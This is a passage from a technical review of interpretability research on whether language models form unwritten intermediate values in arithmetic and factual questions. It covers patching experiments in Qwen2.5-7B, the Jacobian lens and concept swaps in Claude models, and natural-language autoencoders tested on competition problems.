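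The edits suggest that copies account for most of the effect at the end of B's equation. Replacing only the directions for the copied digit at that position produced the donor's answer in 83% of pairs, nearly as often as replacing the whole state. Just before the answer, replacing the directions for the answer produced the donor's answer in 46% of pairs, and replacing those for the copied digit did so in 24%.

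With the copies and the answer removed, the edit had very little effect (1% and 3%), but it also kept only 35–54% of B's directions. Edits that kept a similar share sometimes failed to detect a value that Shalev Merin's small transformers used. These small effects are therefore weak evidence against B.

Because k was the same in both problems, changing B always changed the answer too, so the edit had to exclude the answer. In the earlier test on pairs with equal answers, the edit had to exclude only the copies, which left 85% of B's directions. It is again unclear what the 4% hit rate from that test means.

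In this design the two answers were equal, so replacing the answer's directions should have changed nothing, but it produced the counterfactual answer in 10% of pairs. This probably happened because about 40% of B's subspace lies within the answer's subspace, so the edit also replaced part of B. The rate was 9.8 points higher than with a random subspace, just under the 10-point difference at which the design would have failed its check.

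### Replacing everything between the equation and the answer

Whole-state patches avoid these difficulties, because the researcher doesn't have to find B's directions. They do have to cover every place where B might be. A direct-answer problem with its answer looks like this:

A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2; A? A = 6

Qwen2.5 gives the space before the 6 its own token, and the model predicts the 6 from there. Shalev Merin calls this token the answer position. Five tokens lie between it and the 2 that ends B's equation: the semicolon, the A, the question mark, and then the A and equals sign of the line that the model completes. If the model worked out B while reading and then carried it forward, the value of B would be at these tokens.

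In the relay test, Shalev Merin replaced the whole state at all five tokens with the donor's after every layer from 1 to 27. Patching after only one layer would miss a B that the answer position had read earlier, or that a later layer brought back from B's equation. With the states replaced after every layer, the answer position can get only the donor's information from these five tokens, though it can still read the recipient's k, d₁ and d₂ directly from their own tokens.

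Suppose the recipient is the problem above, with k = 1, B = 5 and the answer 6. The test uses two kinds of donor:

- **Equal answers:** A = 2 + B, B = 2 + 2. Here B is 4, and the answer is also 6.
- **Different answers:** A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 2. Here B is again 4, but k is the same as in the recipient, so the answer is 5.

The predicted answer depends on what the five tokens supply.

| What the model takes from the five tokens | Donor with an equal answer | Donor with a different answer |
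|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| B alone | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| A copy of d₁ alone | 1 + (2 + 2) = 5 | 1 + (2 + 2) = 5 |
| B together with k | 2 + 4 = 6 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| The finished answer | 6 | 5 |

With the equal-answer donor, an answer of 5 belongs to neither problem, so it would clearly show that the model had taken B (or a copied input) from the donor and combined it with its own k. But this pair can't detect a finished answer, or B stored together with k, because the answer would stay 6 in either case. The different-answer donor detects all of these, but an answer of 5 then doesn't show which one the model used, so a researcher who relied on this donor alone could mistake a finished answer for a sub-answer.

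Shalev Merin ran 1,000 pairs for each kind of donor in which d₁ differed, and another 1,000 in which d₂ differed. In every pair, the model had answered both problems correctly. The positive control replaced the states of the number that differed, again after every layer. If d₁ changes from 3 to 2 in the example, the answer should become 1 + (2 + 2) = 5.

| Result | Equal answers, d₁ differs | Equal answers, d₂ differs | Different answers, d₁ differs | Different answers, d₂ differs |
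|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted answer after replacing the five tokens | 0.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 8.3% |
| Original answer after replacing the five tokens | 99.4% | 99.3% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| Predicted answer after replacing the differing number | 90% | 88% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

For the equal-answer pairs, the upper ends of the intervals are 0.7% and 0.6%, well below the 2% limit for a negative result. Since the positive control worked in about nine out of ten cases, this is strong evidence that the model doesn't carry B as a separate value through the tokens after the equation. It also doesn't carry a separate copy of d₁ or d₂ there for later use, because that would have produced the same hits.

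The test leaves out the last token of B's equation, from which the answer position could get B directly. Shalev Merin tested that token with the pairs in which only d₁ and k differed. Both problems in each pair have the same digit there, such as the final 2 in B = 3 + 2 and B = 2 + 2, so copying that digit can't produce the predicted answer. Replacing the token's state after every layer gave the predicted answer in 6% of the equal-answer pairs and 7% of the different-answer pairs. The model may occasionally take something like B from its equation, though a copy of d₁ held at the same token could also explain these results.

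### The 8%, and where it comes from

The different-answer result falls between the limits. Its intervals, about 6–11%, are clearly above zero but not clearly above the 10% that Shalev Merin required for a positive result. Something in the five tokens sometimes supplies the donor's answer. The equal-answer pairs rule out B alone as the main source, but the source could be the finished answer, B together with k, or copies of the inputs together with k.

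To find out where this information was, Shalev Merin replaced the equals sign and the other four tokens separately. This analysis came after the main results and had no decision rule fixed in advance. Replacing the equals sign alone produced the donor's answer in 5.8% of pairs when d₁ differed and 5.4% when d₂ differed. Replacing the other four tokens together produced it in 1.1% and 2.0%. Replacing all five tokens after a single layer had almost no effect at layers 8, 12 and 16, but produced the donor's answer in 2–4% of pairs at the later layers 20, 22 and 23.

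Replacing the state of the question mark, the last token of the prompt, after every layer gave the donor's answer in none of the pairs where d₁ differed and 0.1% of those where d₂ differed. The probe could read B from this token with up to 58% accuracy, so B was decodable there even though it had practically no effect on the answer.

Whether the 8% counts against Kudo and colleagues depends partly on whether the equals sign is part of the output. In their format it is, so a weak trace of the answer there would mean that the model starts to form the answer just before writing the digit, which fits their account. In Shalev Merin's advance plan, the equals sign comes before the answer, so the same trace would be a weak exception. Either way, the trace doesn't support the idea that the model has already formed a sub-answer when it finishes reading the question.

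Patches after single layers also suggest that the model forms a direct answer late. In the equal-answer pairs, replacing d₁'s state after layer 22 gave the predicted answer 70% of the time, but replacing it after layer 23 did so only 2% of the time. For d₂, the rate fell from 40% to 1%. In the different-answer pairs, replacing the state at the answer position after layer 23 produced the donor's answer in 76% of cases when d₁ differed and 95% when d₂ differed. So the model has collected the numbers and largely formed its answer by layer 23 of 28.

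B could still exist briefly at the answer position during those layers. In the equal-answer pairs, replacing the state there after layer 22 gave the predicted answer in 26% of cases when d₂ differed, but only 6% when d₁ differed. If the state mainly carried B, the two rates should be similar, because B differs in both sets. It seems more likely that the state carries a copy of d₂, which arrives before the donor's k has much influence. The tests can't distinguish adding d₁ and d₂ first from combining all three numbers at once.

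### Problems with written steps, and the narrow range of tests

Shalev Merin ran the relay test only on direct answers, so it doesn't cover the condition with written steps, which is the subject of Kudo and colleagues' main claim. In their format, a preliminary check replaced the state at the end of B's equation or at the last prompt token, from layer 12 onwards, and never changed the B that the model wrote. The check covered only 40 pairs, so it is still plausible that such replacements change B up to about 7% of the time. The model also restates B's equation before giving its value, so it could compute B again from the text without using a value it had already formed.

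In the shorter format, where the model writes only B and then A, the edits described earlier showed that nearly all of the effect at the end of B's equation came from the copied digit. The operation swap gave unclear results in both formats. These tests do not show whether the model holds B before it starts to write.

The direct-answer result comes from one of the nine models in the original study and one of its five problem types. The relay test also used a restricted set of numbers, with d₂ never larger than d₁, their sum at most 7, and three values of k for each operation. That allows at most 240 different calculations, so the model could be using a memorised table. The late timing isn't general even in Qwen2.5-7B, which holds the unwritten country at the city's token from layer 4 when it names a capital.

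## Reading silent computation in words on realistic problems

Researchers could look for B in the relay test because every problem had the same two steps. A competition problem may have several routes to its answer, and a researcher may not know which intermediate values to expect. Two tools published in 2026 don't require the researcher to choose a value in advance. The Jacobian lens ranks the words that a state makes the model more likely to write, and a natural-language autoencoder turns a state into a short description in English.

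### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the lens and tested it on Anthropic's Claude models. The method starts from a tiny change to the state at one position and layer. The change spreads through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer states at that position and later ones. For a small enough change, the shift is the change multiplied by a matrix, the Jacobian. Averaging this matrix over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text gives one matrix per layer:

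Jℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over passages and positions with t′ ≥ t

The lens multiplies a state by this matrix and then applies the model's own output layer:

scores = softmax(U · norm(Jℓ · h))

Here norm is the final normalisation step, and U is the matrix that turns a final state into one score per token. Sorting the scores gives a list of the words the state tends to make the model write, either next or later. Setting Jℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

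Without averaging, a small push towards 21 in the sticker problem might mainly make the model more likely to write 17, because it uses the 21 to get 17 there. Averaged over many unrelated texts, the same push should mostly make it more likely to write 21. The tuned lens, an older method, instead fits a linear map to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it often shows the answer early and misses the steps before it.

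Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last token, 21 reached the top of the ranking first, about 71% of the way through the layers. Then 42 reached the top about 8 percentage points later, and 49 did so only in the final layers. On a larger set of order-of-operations problems, the Jacobian lens also recovered known intermediate values considerably better than the logit lens did.

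This is better evidence of step-by-step calculation than a successful probe would be. Nobody fitted the lens to sums, so it could not have learned to add copies of the 4 and the 17. The 21 is also unlikely to come from working backwards from the answer, since it reached the top of the ranking first. But all three numbers had been rising together before they separated, so the order is less clear than this suggests. Gurnee and colleagues report that the same depths mattered for the calculation when they used activation patching.

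The lens has vectors only for single tokens. Qwen2.5 splits 21 into two digits, so its lens has no vector for the whole number. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for longer words by averaging the states just before each word was due, but these vectors sometimes produced the answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

### Swapping one concept for another

To test use, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged two concepts inside a state. Each token has a lens vector, which is its row of the matrix U·Jℓ. Let V hold two of these vectors as columns, one for the concept to remove and one for the concept to insert. The edit is

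h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V⁺h

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the two coordinates, c, for which the mixture of the vectors is closest to h, and σ swaps those coordinates. If a state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the edit leaves 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Everything outside the plane of the two vectors stays the same. Unlike DAS, this method doesn't use the test to choose the vectors.

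When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" at every token changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar factual prompts, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the answer that fit the replacement became the most likely one in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

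The "spider" vector might have contained some of the answer "8". To check for this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers' vectors too and compared the layers at which the two edits worked. Swapping the intermediate concept worked earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This would be hard to explain if that swap worked only because the vector contained some of the answer.

In a second control, the researchers tested whether the lens had found the part of the state that affects the answer. For each intermediate concept, they built a separate vector by averaging states from prompts that implied it. They split this vector into a part that 25 lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The first part usually explained only 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only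 6% when the researchers kept the lens coordinates at their original values.

#### Numbers are harder to swap

The success rates above are for facts, not arithmetic. In another experiment, the concept being replaced appeared in the prompt, as in "the capital of France is". The same swap between two countries had to change the answers to four different questions, and it worked in 42 of 48 cases. The equivalent swaps between number words worked in none of 48 cases.

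Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the part of the state that the lens reads, or that its number representations may not align with the vectors for number words. Either way, the model has to use the number in the question, so swapping that number is a positive control, and the swap fails it. A failed swap on an intermediate sum would therefore be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the sum.

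Swaps did work on one kind of unwritten number, the count of characters per line. The model read a passage with lines of about equal length and was asked which letter that number starts with. For a 46-character line, it answered "F". Gurnee and colleagues then moved every lens coordinate for a number in the forties to the corresponding number in the sixties, and the answer became "S". Across 11 passages, the answer reliably followed the swap. This is good evidence that the model used a count it never wrote, although any number in the sixties would have given the same letter. When the model was asked for the count itself, the same edit produced 65 rather than the expected 66.

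The edit did not change where the model broke the line when it was simply continuing the passage. The line's length must affect where the model breaks it, but evidently not through the lens coordinates. The lens can also clearly show a concept that has no effect. "Spanish" ranked highly while the model was continuing a Spanish passage, but swapping it for "French" left the continuation in fluent Spanish. The same swap changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it.

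#### Removing what the lens finds

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, excluding those for tokens the model was already likely to write next. When they did this across the most layers, accuracy on the two-step factual prompts fell almost to zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less. On GSM8K, Sonnet 4.5 lost considerably more accuracy when it answered directly than when it wrote out its steps.

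This fits the idea that with written steps, the model doesn't have to hold intermediate values internally. But the ten strongest vectors can include words and numbers from the question, so the loss of accuracy doesn't show that the model needed a particular intermediate value.

### An outside review and a replication

Anthropic released code for the lens and invited outside experts to comment (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). In a public review, an interpretability researcher found the arithmetic result persuasive, partly because estimating the number vectors from average differences between states pointed to the same layers. The researcher also noted that the charts show only some of the model's layers, so the steps may be less sharply separated than they look.

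The reviewer's main objection is that the lens only approximates what the model represents. It misses concepts that have no single token and sometimes shows concepts that aren't there. These errors matter more in an intervention, because an edit adds the vector's error along with the concept, and an ablation removes only part of the concept. The reviewer therefore considers the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and wants more data on false positives. The lens also shows which values a model holds but not how the model computes them.

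The reviewer also considered whether the factual swaps could work without a real intermediate step. "France" and "Paris" might share a general French component, which the model could combine with the request for a capital. Replacing "France" would then change the answer directly. The difference in timing is evidence against this in Claude. But in the reviewer's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer worked about equally well on some prompts.

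The replication otherwise found broadly similar results, using only 25 passages to compute the average. It shows the method isn't specific to Claude but doesn't report a hit rate for intermediate values in arithmetic.

### Natural-language autoencoders

A ranked list can include 21 and 42 without showing how they are related. A description in sentences could, in principle, contain the whole calculation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The verbalizer receives one state and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the state. Training reduces the average squared error:

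loss = average of |h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))|²

The two models first learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each state. The verbalizer then trains with reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The autoencoders for Claude models eventually accounted for 60–80% of the variance in states from ordinary text.

This training rewards descriptions that are useful to the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often get the theme right but the details wrong. For example, when a text is about a dynasty, the description might name a king from that dynasty who isn't in the text. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

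To test whether a described concept affects the output, researchers edit the description, reconstruct a state from each version, and steer the model along the difference between the two states. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose second line would end in "rabbit". When the researchers edited the description to be about a mouse and steered strongly enough, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

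### Competition problems answered directly

*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (2026) tested publicly available autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 900 competition problems from American middle schools and Hungarian high schools. Each prompt contained ten examples, five copies of the problem and an instruction to answer immediately. The verbalizer described the model's state at the last token before the answer, about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

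Gemma answered 15% of the problems correctly and Llama 18%. A model may be guessing on problems that are too hard for it, so the evaluation focuses on the 123 problems that Claude Opus 4.5 rated easiest. Gemma and Llama each got 45 of these right. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded every description, and the evaluation used the median grade.

| What the description contained | Gemma, 45 correct answers | Llama, 45 correct answers | Gemma, 78 wrong answers | Llama, 78 wrong answers |
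|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 84% | 78% | 47% | 38% |
| The model's answer, clearly ahead of other numbers | 42% | 44% | 0% | 10% |
| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to the answer | 76% | 60% | 14% | 21% |
| A reasonably coherent line of reasoning | 16% | 16% | 1% | 0% |

The results for Qwen2.5 were much worse. The individual graders also agreed only moderately on intermediate values, so small differences in those grades mean little.

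One of the best descriptions came from a problem about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It contained the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), the unsimplified value 14/7 and the answer, 2, along with some irrelevant numbers.

More often, the description contained only a fragment of the computation. In one problem, 12 boys and 3 leaders needed 3 bottles of water each, and Gemma correctly gave the total as 45. The description included 15 team members, matching the intermediate value 12 + 3, but it never included the addition itself. Its only complete equation was "15 × 4 = 15".

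### How a verbalizer could invent the steps

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so it can do more than add two copied numbers. If the state contains enough of the question and a likely answer, the verbalizer could make up plausible steps connecting them. The difference between right and wrong answers in the table fits this explanation, since convincing steps are easier to invent for a correct answer. It also fits genuine reasoning, which should lead to correct answers more often.

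The evaluation tried to separate these possibilities by checking how well the descriptions reconstruct the states. It compared each autoencoder's error with the error from always guessing the average state:

unexplained fraction = autoencoder's error / average state's error

A result above 1 means the average was the better guess. Qwen2.5's result was above 1 even across different problems. When the problems differed only in the price of a can of soup, all three models' results were above 1. Gemma's descriptions still contained some information about the price, but Qwen2.5's seemed to contain none. This tool is too imprecise to reliably distinguish an intermediate value of 15 from one of 16.

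In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions after seeing each problem but not the model's state. The best of ten imitations led to a reconstruction as good as the real description's, although a single imitation usually did worse. The real descriptions may still contain information that the problem doesn't, but their reconstruction scores don't show it.

A related tool, the activation oracle, provides clearer evidence of invention. It answers questions about a model's states but isn't trained to reconstruct them. When the oracle for Qwen3-8B was given the states from the problem's text, it reliably wrote good solutions with the right answer. It did so about as often when Qwen3-8B got the problem badly wrong, which suggests that the oracle was solving the problem itself.

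Without those states, the oracle sometimes described a different problem. Qwen3-8B had correctly divided 128 students into 16 teams of 8, but the oracle described dividing 32 people into 4 groups. The evaluation's graders gave this description the highest mark for coherence.

### Correcting a mistake by editing its description

Steering can test whether the described reasoning affects the answer. One problem asked for the smallest positive n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, which gives 65 and 63, but Gemma answered 561. Its description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. Replacing that mention with a phrase about powers of two and steering along the difference made Gemma answer 6.

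The controls undermine this apparently successful use test. The evaluation included 65 problems where the description seemed to contain an editable error. Steering with a problem's own vector corrected 11 of them, and steering with a vector from a random other problem corrected 10. Claude Opus 4.7 could also guess the Carmichael mistake from the question and the wrong answer alone.

The correct answer was a poor target for this test. Gemma may already have been close to giving it, so disturbing the state in almost any direction could produce it. In Llama, steering on the ten most promising problems sometimes changed the answer, but never to the correct one.

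### A formula for the diagonals of an octagon

Gemma correctly answered that a convex octagon has 20 diagonals. The description of its state included the general formula for a polygon with n sides:

number of diagonals = n(n − 3)/2

Each corner connects by a diagonal to every corner except itself and its two neighbours, and dividing by 2 avoids counting each diagonal twice. For an octagon, the steps are 8 − 3 = 5, 8 × 5 = 40, and 40 / 2 = 20. Neither 5 nor 40 appeared in the description.

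Gemma could have calculated the answer from the formula. Or it could have recalled both the formula and the fact that an octagon has 20 diagonals, without using the formula. The verbalizer might also have recognised the topic and supplied the formula itself.

Two checks provide a little more evidence. When the prompt gave n = 8 and asked for n(n − 3)/2, Gemma answered correctly, so it can do the calculation without written steps. In descriptions of neighbouring layers, the formula first appeared consistently at layer 38 and the answer at layer 39, whereas a memorised answer might have appeared well before the formula. But one layer leaves very little room for a subtraction, a multiplication and a division in sequence. The verbalizer is also noisy and was trained on layer 41, so a one-layer difference is weak evidence.

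A better test would change the formula in the description to n(n − 4)/2 and steer Gemma along the difference between the two descriptions. If Gemma calculates from the formula, it should answer 8 × 4/2 = 16, a number not in the original description. If it has memorized the answer, it should still answer 20. The test would also need a positive control and, for comparison, vectors from unrelated problems.

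### Presence, use and larger models

The two tools differ most in how they can be wrong about whether a value is present. The lens applies a fixed calculation, so it can't solve the problem itself, but it can miss values or show misleading words. A verbalizer can express a method or a relation between numbers, but the researcher then has to rule out that it worked these out from the question. In tests of whether the model uses a value, lens swaps have worked well for unwritten facts and had mixed results for numbers. Editing a verbalizer's descriptions has changed a planned rhyme about half the time, but on competition problems it did no better than unrelated vectors.

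The Claude results extend the evidence to models much larger than the 7-billion-parameter ones used in most earlier tests. They make it likely that such models form intermediate values when they answer short arithmetic problems directly. They don't establish how often the models do so on competition problems, and outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude's internal states.

The weak results from the public autoencoders also don't show that larger models do little silent reasoning, or that better autoencoders would fail to describe it. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* suggests running the same tests on frontier models and raises the possibility that the open models had little reasoning to describe. Blocking the last token's access to all but the early layers of the tokens between it and the problem had a fairly small effect, so most of the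 relevant work seems to happen at the last token. This agrees with the relay test in Qwen2.5-7B.
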